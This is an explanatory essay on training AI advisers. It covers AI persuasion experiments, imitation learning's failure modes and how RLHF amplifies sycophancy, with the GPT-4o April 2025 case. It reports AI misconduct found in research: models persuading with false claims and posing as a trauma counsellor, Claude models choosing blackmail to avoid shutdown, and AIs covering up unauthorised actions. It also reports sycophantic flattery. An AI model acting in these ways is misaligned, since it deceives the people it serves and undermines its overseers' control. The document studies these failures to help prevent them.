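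Hackenburg and colleagues tried hard to find people who could win. They began with a sample of ordinary online workers. They then ran a tournament in which 1,154 workers competed over four rounds and took roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. For the third experiment the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All of them lost to the AI:

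| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, and even the largest of the 318 estimates did not exceed the AI's. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

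The coaching in the last row was part of the second experiment. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily be chance.

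The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero when the researchers held some of the AI conversations to roughly human length and speed. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. Under the limits, the AI's checkable claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so a false claim seems to have been about as persuasive as a true one.

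In the fourth experiment, participants who had talked to an AI, Claude Opus 4.6, or to a canvasser could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for that charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that gifts of less than a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. That seems fair, because people are less careful with pennies from a study bonus than with a monthly payment.

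Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders, initially 7.3 points, was now too small for the study to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared.

Models have probably become more persuasive quite quickly. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, had the older model Llama 3.1 405B hold 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. It won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth of 21 by average score. Raters scored it higher than the humans for clarity and confidence but about the same for evidence and how convincing it was. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on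 19,145 people. The models moved opinion more than standard campaign advertisements did, and Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The first study counted wins and the second measured changes of opinion, so the two don't form a strict trend. Persuasiveness also doesn't simply follow the maker's general reputation for capability, so a developer would have to test the particular model she means to train.

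### Persuasion without a captive audience

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The study assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and by 21 points on the yes-or-no question.

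Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise found little sign of AI persuasion in politics. In the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign that sent voters AI-written text messages got replies from only 1.7% of them. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet Democrats did better in key races than polls had predicted, though this is weak evidence because so many other things affect an election. Tadepalli's explanation is that people in experiments agree to give their attention, while outside experiments getting that attention is most of the difficulty in persuading people.

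Linch likewise puts current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and holding attention. But he cites a case in which a laboratory test underestimated a model's persuasiveness. OpenAI's raters had placed GPT-4o's arguments at around the 78th percentile of those on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When researchers in Zurich secretly deployed the model on the forum, its accounts reached the 98th percentile, partly through lies such as posing as a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had come to read arguments, so this case doesn't contradict Tadepalli.

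### Voters and judges

A judge who supplies approval ratings has to read what the model writes, so the limit Tadepalli describes gives her little protection. She is more like Hackenburg's participants, who were paid to sit through a conversation, than like a voter who ignores a text message. The fading of the effect doesn't help her much either, because under approval training the effect has to last only until she enters a score, whereas in politics it has to last until election day. The result on covert persuasion is more reassuring about the danger that a model might gradually shift its judges' standards over months of otherwise useful work.

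Still, swaying the public on request is a different task from fooling a trained judge. In these experiments developers or researchers told the models to persuade, whereas a model under approval training has no such instruction, and training pushes it towards whatever raises its score. The participants were also judging policies, on which reasonable people differ, while a judge usually has to decide whether a reply is correct or sound, and may have training, a written guide, a search engine and a second reply to compare. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that even a warning helps. On 60 British policy issues where AI had proved especially persuasive, telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them weakened its effect on every issue, by an estimated two points or more, while a plain label did little. A professional judge should be at least as wary from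 the start as those participants.

Wariness may not be enough if the judge can't tell true claims from false ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that in an earlier study in *Science*, the more persuasive models gave less accurate information.

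*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring approval itself. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against it. If those ratings had been the reward, training would have favoured the misleading model.

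The same study shows why a model's ability to mislead people and its inclination to do so need separate tests. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at spreading conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. A model that can fool people may not do so until something pushes it to. In the study that push came from an instruction, and in approval training it could come from the reward. Later experiments with misled evaluators have examined this possibility more directly.

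So a developer has to run the test on her own judges. She can take replies that they rated highly, have someone with more time and better sources check each one, and record how many are unsound. She then repeats this with best-of-N, letting the judges pick the best of 4, 16 and 64 replies. If the unsound share rises with N, as flattery did in the restaurant example, the judges' ratings reward something besides quality, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. If the share falls, approval is probably safe for this task at that level of optimisation, though stronger training could still produce replies that no sample of 64 contained. The test also needs a checker who is better than the judges. On tasks where the model knows more than anyone available to check it, a low count of unsound replies could mean either that the judges are reliable or that the checker was fooled too.

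## Training by imitation when the model cannot match the demonstrator

A developer who finds that her model can persuade its judges may train it by imitation instead, even though it copies badly. But a poor copy of a careful adviser does not always behave like a careful but less useful adviser, as a simple example from Christiano shows.

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks by demonstration. The person stacks them in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. The developer would like the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the person never does this, so by many natural measures of similarity the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

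To check this, suppose instead that the person stacks quickly in 90% of trials and fails in 10%, and the robot can only stack slowly or fail.

| | Robot always fails | Robot fails 10% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | Robot always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same as the person in a given trial | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| KL divergence of the robot from the person | 2.3 nats | infinite | infinite |
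| Training loss on each failed demonstration | 0 | 2.3 nats | infinite |
| Average probability, according to a classifier, that the robot's attempt is the person's | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| Trials that end with stacked blocks | 0% | 90% | 100% |

A robot that always fails to stack anything scores best on every measure of imitation. Its KL(robot || person) is ln(1/0.10), or 2.3 nats, because it always fails and the person fails a tenth of the time. Any chance of the robot stacking slowly would make the divergence infinite, because the person never stacks slowly.

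Ordinary imitation training (maximum likelihood) minimises the divergence in the opposite order, KL(person || robot). Nine demonstrations in ten are fast stacks, which the robot can't do, so they add the same loss whatever it learns. Strictly, that loss is infinite unless the robot has some tiny chance of a fast stack. Only the failed demonstrations affect what the robot learns, and it makes them most probable by always failing.

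A developer could instead train a classifier to distinguish the person's attempts from the robot's, and reward the robot when the classifier rates its attempt as possibly the person's. A slow stack immediately identifies the robot. If the robot always fails, and the classifier receives equal numbers of attempts from each, one failure in eleven is the person's, so the classifier can't be certain that a failed attempt is the robot's.

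A more skilful demonstrator doesn't solve the problem. If the person failed only once in 1,000 trials, the robot that always fails would be 6.9 nats away, while the one that stacks slowly would still be infinitely far away.

One reply to Christiano was that the developer should use a measure that treats a slow stack as close to a fast one. Suppose she puts them 1 unit apart and a collapse 10 units from either. She scores each robot by how far its behaviour would have to move, on average, to match the person's. The robot that always fails scores 9, the one that always stacks slowly scores 1.9, and the one that fails 10% of the time scores 0.9, the best of the three. This works because she has already decided what matters about stacking blocks. Nobody has a comparable measure for letters of advice, where "do put in everything" and "don't put in everything" differ by only a few characters.

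Christiano concluded that imitation doesn't guarantee that a system will never do anything its user wouldn't do. The user shouldn't want that guarantee anyway, because a robot can be useful by doing something she never does. He thought it sensible to fall back on maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. Such a score is an approval signal, though, and he still hoped to repair imitation to avoid some of the problems of maximising.

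### Why copying can be harder than the task

The person can get around the robot's physical limits by operating it by remote control, so that every demonstration uses movements it can make. But Christiano pointed out that a robot may fail to learn the right behaviour even when its body allows it. The model may be too small or have seen too few demonstrations, and training may get stuck on a mediocre solution. A robot that has learned from its own play may never have come across anything like the person's method.

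Copying an expert also leaves a system less freedom than doing the task its own way, because it has to reproduce the expert's choices, including those that don't affect the result. Language models have a further difficulty because they write one token at a time. Suppose an adviser's reply begins "There are four problems with this plan". To predict the word "four", the model has to work out how many problems the adviser will list before it has written any of them down. If it were writing its own reply, it could start with the first problem it noticed.

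An approximate copy may also lose what made the original useful. Christiano's example is a robot arm that picks up a glass. If the copy's path stays within two centimetres of the original, its average error is small, but the fingers may miss the glass or knock it over. A loss that averages the error over the whole path gives the last few centimetres no more weight than the first.

The problem with the collapsing blocks can also arise with the restaurant letter. Suppose the adviser usually works through the friend's accounts and finds the weak figure, but one time in ten she is busy and replies that she can't comment on individual businesses. A model that can't analyse accounts could still help the client by listing questions to ask her friend. But no adviser sends such a list, and the model can copy the brush-off perfectly. Unlike the robot, it can also write something that reads like an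 analysis of the accounts.

### Learning to invent

Suppose the adviser has read the restaurant's lease and mentions in her reply that it ends in March. The model is given the client's letter but not the lease. If it has no evidence about the date, it does best by giving each month a probability of 1/12, for a loss of ln 12, or 2.48 nats. If it kept half of its probability for saying that it doesn't know the date, each month would get 1/24 and the loss would be 3.18 nats. The adviser knows the date and never says otherwise, so reserving probability for the honest answer adds 0.69 nats to the model's loss. After training on enough such letters, the model will name a month in the adviser's assured tone and be wrong eleven times out of twelve.

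Like stacking slowly in Christiano's example, admitting ignorance is the best thing the model can do here, but the demonstrator never does it. The model can also learn the opposite mistake. If the adviser writes that she isn't sure about a tax rule the model knows from pretraining, the model learns to claim ignorance of something it knows. An unevenly capable model may learn both mistakes from the same letters, because the letters reflect what the adviser knows rather than what the model knows.

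Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) may have come across the same effect in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to teach models the content of Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its Claude models should behave and why. They trained some models on documents about the constitution and others on the same material rewritten as chats in which an assistant answers a person's question. For every type of document, the models trained on the documents did better on tests of factual recall and hallucination (making up facts) than those trained on the chat version. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions.

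Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents during pretraining, and learns from chats mostly how to use the facts it has. When the assistant in a chat states something that is new to the model, the model might learn that the statement is true. It might also learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about that subject.

The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one. The models trained on documents also remembered the constitution better, and a model that remembers more has less to invent. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents worked better. The lease calculation gives a good reason to expect invention, but this experiment is only suggestive evidence for it.

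A developer can test her own model more directly. She trains one copy on confident answers containing facts the model hasn't learned, and another on equally confident answers containing facts it has already learned. Then she asks both copies unrelated questions whose answers neither could have learned. If the first copy makes up more answers, the gap in knowledge is the cause, since the demonstrations had the same tone.

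### When one mistake leads to another

An invented detail can also lead to further errors. If the model invents a March end date for the lease, it may then recommend a March deadline and a budget to match. No adviser's letter contains a budget based on a false date, so the model's demonstrations don't cover this situation.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for tasks with many steps. Standard supervised learning assumes that a model's inputs in use will resemble those in training, but an imitator's own actions change the inputs it receives later. Let T be the number of steps and ε the rate at which the model departs from the demonstrator in situations that the demonstrator gets into. If each step can cost at most 1, then

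cost of the model ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

If a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step and its errors don't cause further errors, it will make an average of 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step financial plan. The bound allows an average of up to 10, because it grows with the square of the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that on some tasks the number of extra mistakes does grow this fast.

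If the model never recovers from a slip, making a task ten times longer can produce about 75 times as many bad steps. Over 100 steps, the model has a 9.5% chance of slipping, and because every step after a slip is also bad, a plan has 4.9 bad steps on average. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of a slip is 63% and the average is 368 bad steps.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

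1. Record the demonstrator doing the task, and train the model on these demonstrations.
2. Let the model do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would do in each of them, and add her answers to the data.
4. Train the model on all the data so far and return to step 2. After enough rounds, keep the version that does best on a validation set.

The model now learns what to do after its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, where a person demonstrated, and on Super Mario Bros., where a planning program served as the expert. On-policy distillation applies a similar idea to language models.

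If the model has an error rate of ε in the situations it gets itself into, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If she can correct the mistake at a cost of 1, the bound for the 100-step plan is 0.1. If the model has already sent the client's savings to the restaurant, nobody may be able to correct the mistake, and u could be as high as 100, which brings the bound back to 10. DAgger's own guarantee also includes a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task.

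DAgger helps much less when the model lacks the demonstrator's skill. The adviser may explain how to repair a muddled cash-flow forecast, but if the model can't make that repair, ε stays high no matter how many rounds of corrections she provides.

Later work suggests that the quadratic penalty may be avoidable. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which developers use for language models. Earlier analyses had counted the steps on which the model chose a different action from the demonstrator. The logarithmic loss instead adds up −ln π over all the steps of a demonstration, where π is the probability the model gives to the demonstrator's action. This sum equals −ln of the probability of the whole sequence. A model with a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step gives a faultless 100-step demonstration a probability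 of 90%, but a 1,000-step one only 37%. A longer task therefore gives the model more chances to go wrong, but its longer demonstrations also make a faulty model easier to detect.

Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the task's length if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and the model uses the same parameters at every step. A task ten times longer requires ten times as many demonstrations, whereas the older analysis implied a hundred times as many. The number needn't grow at all if the total reward at stake doesn't grow with the task's length. They also proved that DAgger-style corrections can't improve on this without further assumptions about the policies. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the imitation worse. The results for generating text were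 similar but less clear-cut.

Two of the conditions matter for advice letters. Advisers don't always write the same thing, and when a demonstrator's actions vary at random, the quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from. The main results also assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly. Foster and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend the theory to models that can't do this, but no extension can remove the gap between the demonstrator and the model's best possible copy. The block-stacking robot would still fail every time, regardless of the task's length.

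Imitation is harder for physical robots than for language models. A language model picks each token from a fixed list, whereas a robot's movements vary continuously, so a copy can be slightly off at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the copy is as accurate as possible in the situations the demonstrator encounters. If an error doubled at each step, one millimetre would become about a metre after ten steps. Longer demonstrations don't help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites proof that no change to the learning procedure can prevent this growth, so it studies other interventions, including different ways of collecting the demonstrations.

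### Whether a poor copy can keep good values

Developers also use demonstrations to teach a model how to behave, which may not require copying them exactly. A model that can't match the adviser's analysis might still learn to be as candid as she is.

The main experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* bear on this possibility. Kutasov and colleagues tested models on fictional dilemmas in which they could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Earlier Claude models had sometimes chosen blackmail to avoid being shut down. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data couldn't have included it.

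The researchers first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and doesn't give in. Average misbehaviour on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's approval training worked even less well, probably because its scores were unreliable in such situations.

Next, the researchers gave the demonstrating model extra instructions, such as to be open and to respect established rules, and deleted these instructions before training on its replies. The assistant in the transcripts still resisted the temptation, but it now tended to reason about its values while doing so. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

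In another set of transcripts, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user might, for instance, be able to reach a reasonable goal by getting round someone's oversight. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens in which the assistant itself resists temptation, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment. Before training, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely. This step was crucial, as misbehaviour was 19% without it.

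The advice transcripts are very unlike the tests, in which the model acts on its own and uses software tools, so the models must have learned something more general than a stock response to temptation. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrating good behaviour is often insufficient, and that also teaching the reasons for it works better. This is encouraging for imitation, because a model may be able to learn a reason for candour even if it can't do the analysis that the adviser is being candid about.

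But these models were not copying a far more capable demonstrator. Sonnet 4 itself wrote the advice, with extra instructions and a chance to revise, so the demonstrations were probably well within the student's reach. The experiment tests whether values carry over from one kind of situation to another, but not whether they carry over when a model poorly imitates a much more capable demonstrator.

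Evidence on training with documents is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In another experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Two months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had found a much weaker effect. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another on the same number about AIs that choose badly. A third copy skipped this stage, and all three then had the same training in reasoning.

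On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the two that had read documents mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the third. On agentic tests, all three had about the same average scores. The two companies' experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. OpenAI used fictional scenarios from another research group, followed by mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training. Anthropic used documents describing one particular character, followed by reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

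By May 2026 Anthropic had applied its methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it still has unwanted behaviour to explain. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. He writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to examine its models' inner workings to understand such behaviour and to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. These incidents may have had causes other than narrow learning.

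However, *Teaching Claude Why* also contains a clear case of narrow learning. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on those scenarios. A developer can therefore expect a model to apply some values learned from demonstrations in new situations, but she can't tell how far they will generalize without testing.

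### How each failure shows itself

A developer who watches only the training loss may miss all of these failures, because the loss can fall steadily and then level off even when any of them occurs.

If the model has learned only the part of the job it can do, it will send a different mix of replies than the demonstrators do. Suppose advisers send a brush-off to 10% of clients and the model sends one to 60%. Each brush-off looks normal by itself, so the developer should sort the replies by type and compare the proportions before reading any for quality.

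Invented facts are harder to notice, since the model's letters contain as many dates and figures as the advisers' letters. Asking the same question several times in separate conversations exposes many of them. If the model is choosing among twelve equally likely months, the chance that five answers all agree is about 1 in 21,000. But agreement doesn't prove that the model knows the answer, because it may make the same guess each time. The developer also needs some letters whose missing facts she can look up, and some to which the only right answer is that nobody could know.

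When errors compound, the model's work gets worse as the task goes on. To test for this, the developer can give the model the first 50 steps of an adviser's financial plan and ask for the next step, then do the same with 50 steps of the model's own work. If the model continues the adviser's plan well but its own badly, DAgger-style corrections should help. If it continues both badly, it probably lacks the skill, and more corrections will teach it little.

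A model that has learned good behaviour too narrowly does very well on tests that resemble its training and much worse elsewhere. To detect this, the developer has to keep whole types of situation out of both the training data and the tests she uses to choose that data. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on scenarios close to the test because the measured rate of misbehaviour falls while misbehaviour in other situations hardly changes.

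## Training by approval and the growth of sycophancy

A developer whose model copies its demonstrators badly may turn to approval. The model then learns whatever the judges prefer, and judges often prefer a reply that agrees with the client. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, follow this preference from the judges' ratings to the model's behaviour. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for approval training on people's ratings.)

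Suppose the client also says in her letter that she can take her money out of the restaurant whenever she likes. She is wrong, because her friend's contract locks it in for five years. The base policy endorses her belief in 30% of its replies and corrects it in the other 70%. Whether approval training improves on this depends on how much reward each kind of reply earns.

### From comparisons to a reward

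When judges choose between two replies at a time, the reward model gives each reply a number r, commonly by assuming the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Only the difference between the two replies' rewards matters. If judges prefer an endorsing reply to a correcting one 62% of the time, the reward model fits their choices by giving the endorsing reply a reward 0.5 higher.

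Real replies vary in quality, so Shapira and colleagues average over all pairs that contain one endorsing and one correcting reply:

B = average of ln( P / (1 − P) )

where P is the probability that judges prefer the endorsing reply. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges correctly and the reward model has enough data, B equals the average reward of endorsing replies minus the average reward of correcting ones. When the model describes the judges only roughly, a positive B still guarantees a positive difference, provided that B is large compared with the error.

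B can be negative even when endorsing replies win most of their comparisons. Suppose 90% of endorsing replies are tactful and win 60% of their comparisons, while the other 10% gush and win only 1%. Endorsing replies then win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is about −0.1 because the reward model gives the gushing replies very low scores to fit their near-constant losses. A developer who only counts wins could get the direction of the bias wrong.

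Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why judges might lean towards agreement. A judge may find the endorsing reply kinder, even though she knows the client is mistaken, or she may share the client's mistake. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, so they conjecture, but haven't tested, that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent judges. They also recount that Sharma and colleagues, in work first published in 2023, found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

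Balancing the data doesn't remove this bias. Judges may prefer responses that agree with the user whether the user supports a tax or opposes it, and a reward model trained on both sets of ratings learns that agreement is good. Checking whether the judges agree with one another doesn't help much either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that conditions raters share can bias them all in the same direction, and standard agreement checks don't remove that kind of bias.

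### What optimisation does with the difference

In symbols, the policy that best balances reward against KL divergence from the base policy is

π(y) = π_base(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

Z, the rescaling factor, is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's replies. Let A(y) be 1 if a reply endorses the client's belief and 0 if it corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that

(share of endorsing replies under π) − (share under π_base) = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

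where Cov is the covariance across the base policy's replies. In words, endorsement becomes more common exactly when endorsing replies tend to have larger values of e^(βr) than correcting ones. The theorem holds for any other trait a developer can score, such as rudeness or length.

In the example, every correcting reply gets a reward of 0 and every endorsing reply gets 0.5. At β = 1, Z is 0.7 + 0.3 · e^0.5, or 1.195. For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance is the share of replies with the trait times the share without it, times the difference in average e^(βr) between the two groups. Here that is 0.3 · 0.7 · 0.649, or 0.136. Dividing by Z gives 0.114, so endorsement rises from 30% to about 41%. The table gives the results for stronger optimisation, for a reward that favours correction, and for a model that is almost sure of the facts.

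| Optimisation strength β | Base policy endorses 30%; agreement earns 0.5 more | Base policy endorses 30%; correction earns 0.5 more | Base policy endorses 0.1%; agreement earns 0.5 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.3% | 13% |

Since β multiplies the reward, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. For small β there is a simpler test, the mean-gap condition. Endorsement increases if endorsing replies earn more on average than correcting ones:

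E[r | A = 1] > E[r | A = 0]

The increase is roughly β · p · (1 − p) times the difference between these averages, where p is the base policy's share of endorsing replies. In the example, this formula gives 10.5 percentage points at β = 1, close to the exact increase of 11.4 points.

The condition can fail when β is large, because e^(βr) gives most weight to the few replies with the highest rewards. Suppose correcting replies always earn 1, while endorsing replies earn 0 nine times in ten and 2 the tenth time. Correction then earns more on average, 1 against 0.2. At β = 1, endorsement falls from 30% to 21%, but at β = 4 it rises to 70%, because the few endorsing replies that judges rate highest get most of the weight. A developer who had tested only β = 1 would have concluded that the ratings reduced sycophancy. The reverse can happen if the rare high-scoring replies are corrections.

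### Why a confident model barely moves

The factor p · (1 − p) explains the last column of the table. It is 0.21 when the base policy endorses the belief 30% of the time, and about 0.001 when it does so once in a thousand replies. The same preference among the judges therefore has about 1/200 of the effect at first in the second case. Training can only make a reply more common if the base policy already writes it sometimes, and a model that is sure of the contract's terms hardly ever writes the endorsing reply.

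Very strong optimisation can overcome this protection, as the 13% at β = 10 shows. The protection also depends on the model remaining confident after the client has stated her belief. A model that answers correctly when nobody suggests otherwise, but wavers when the client sounds sure, has a p well above zero on the letters that matter. For an unevenly capable model, approval training should therefore do the most damage on subjects where its knowledge is shaky, which are also the subjects where it is hardest to copy an expert.

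### Measuring the tilt

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. In their prompts, a user either added a mistaken guess to a question or challenged the model's first answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says he thinks so but isn't sure. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected him, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

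On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies received higher rewards on average. The share was slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user offered a guess. The share was similar for three reward models that ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so using a larger one didn't solve the problem.

To test whether this tilt predicts behaviour, the researchers divided the prompts by its direction and applied best-of-N to replies from a different model. As N grew, the selected replies agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A separate theorem covers best-of-N, with U^(N−1) in place of e^(βr). U is the fraction of the base policy's replies that score no higher than a given reply, so U^(N−1) is the chance that the reply scores at least as high as N − 1 others drawn from that policy.

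The result is good evidence of the direction of the effect, but weaker evidence of its size in commercial models. The opposite instructions may have changed the tone of the replies as well as their content, and a reward model might score an encouraging tone highly regardless of content. Leading developers often use much larger, private reward models. The theory also assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation.

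After approval training, a model was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts than the fine-tuned model it started from, even though the reward favoured correction on most prompts. This can happen because a prompt has more influence when the base policy is undecided and the difference in reward is large, so a minority of prompts can outweigh the rest. But the result comes from a single pair of models, and Shapira and colleagues didn't measure whether this explains it.

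### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product involved approval from ordinary users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

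The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To see how a change of weights could increase sycophancy, suppose the primary signal scores correction 0.5 higher than agreement, while the user ratings score agreement 0.8 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the combined reward is 0.24 higher for correction. With equal weights, it is 0.15 higher for agreement. For a base policy that endorses a false belief 30% of the time, training at β = 4 lowers endorsement to 14% with the first weighting and raises it to 44% with the second.

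The person who gives a thumbs-up usually also wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to be the worst for sycophancy. OpenAI still found the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company's explanation was an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of its other changes, which included how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. In its first statement, quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

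OpenAI's checks before the release failed for a related reason. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. The trial measured approval, so it had much the same bias as the reward and could not reveal that bias. OpenAI's other behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

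### How users rate agreement

Later experiments have confirmed that users tend to give agreeable models higher ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a model over eight turns. Participants whose model affirmed whatever they had done trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again, than those whose model did not. They also rated its replies as about 9% better, according to the study's 2025 preprint.

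People differ on whether they prefer a model that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled versions of a model: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming version. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

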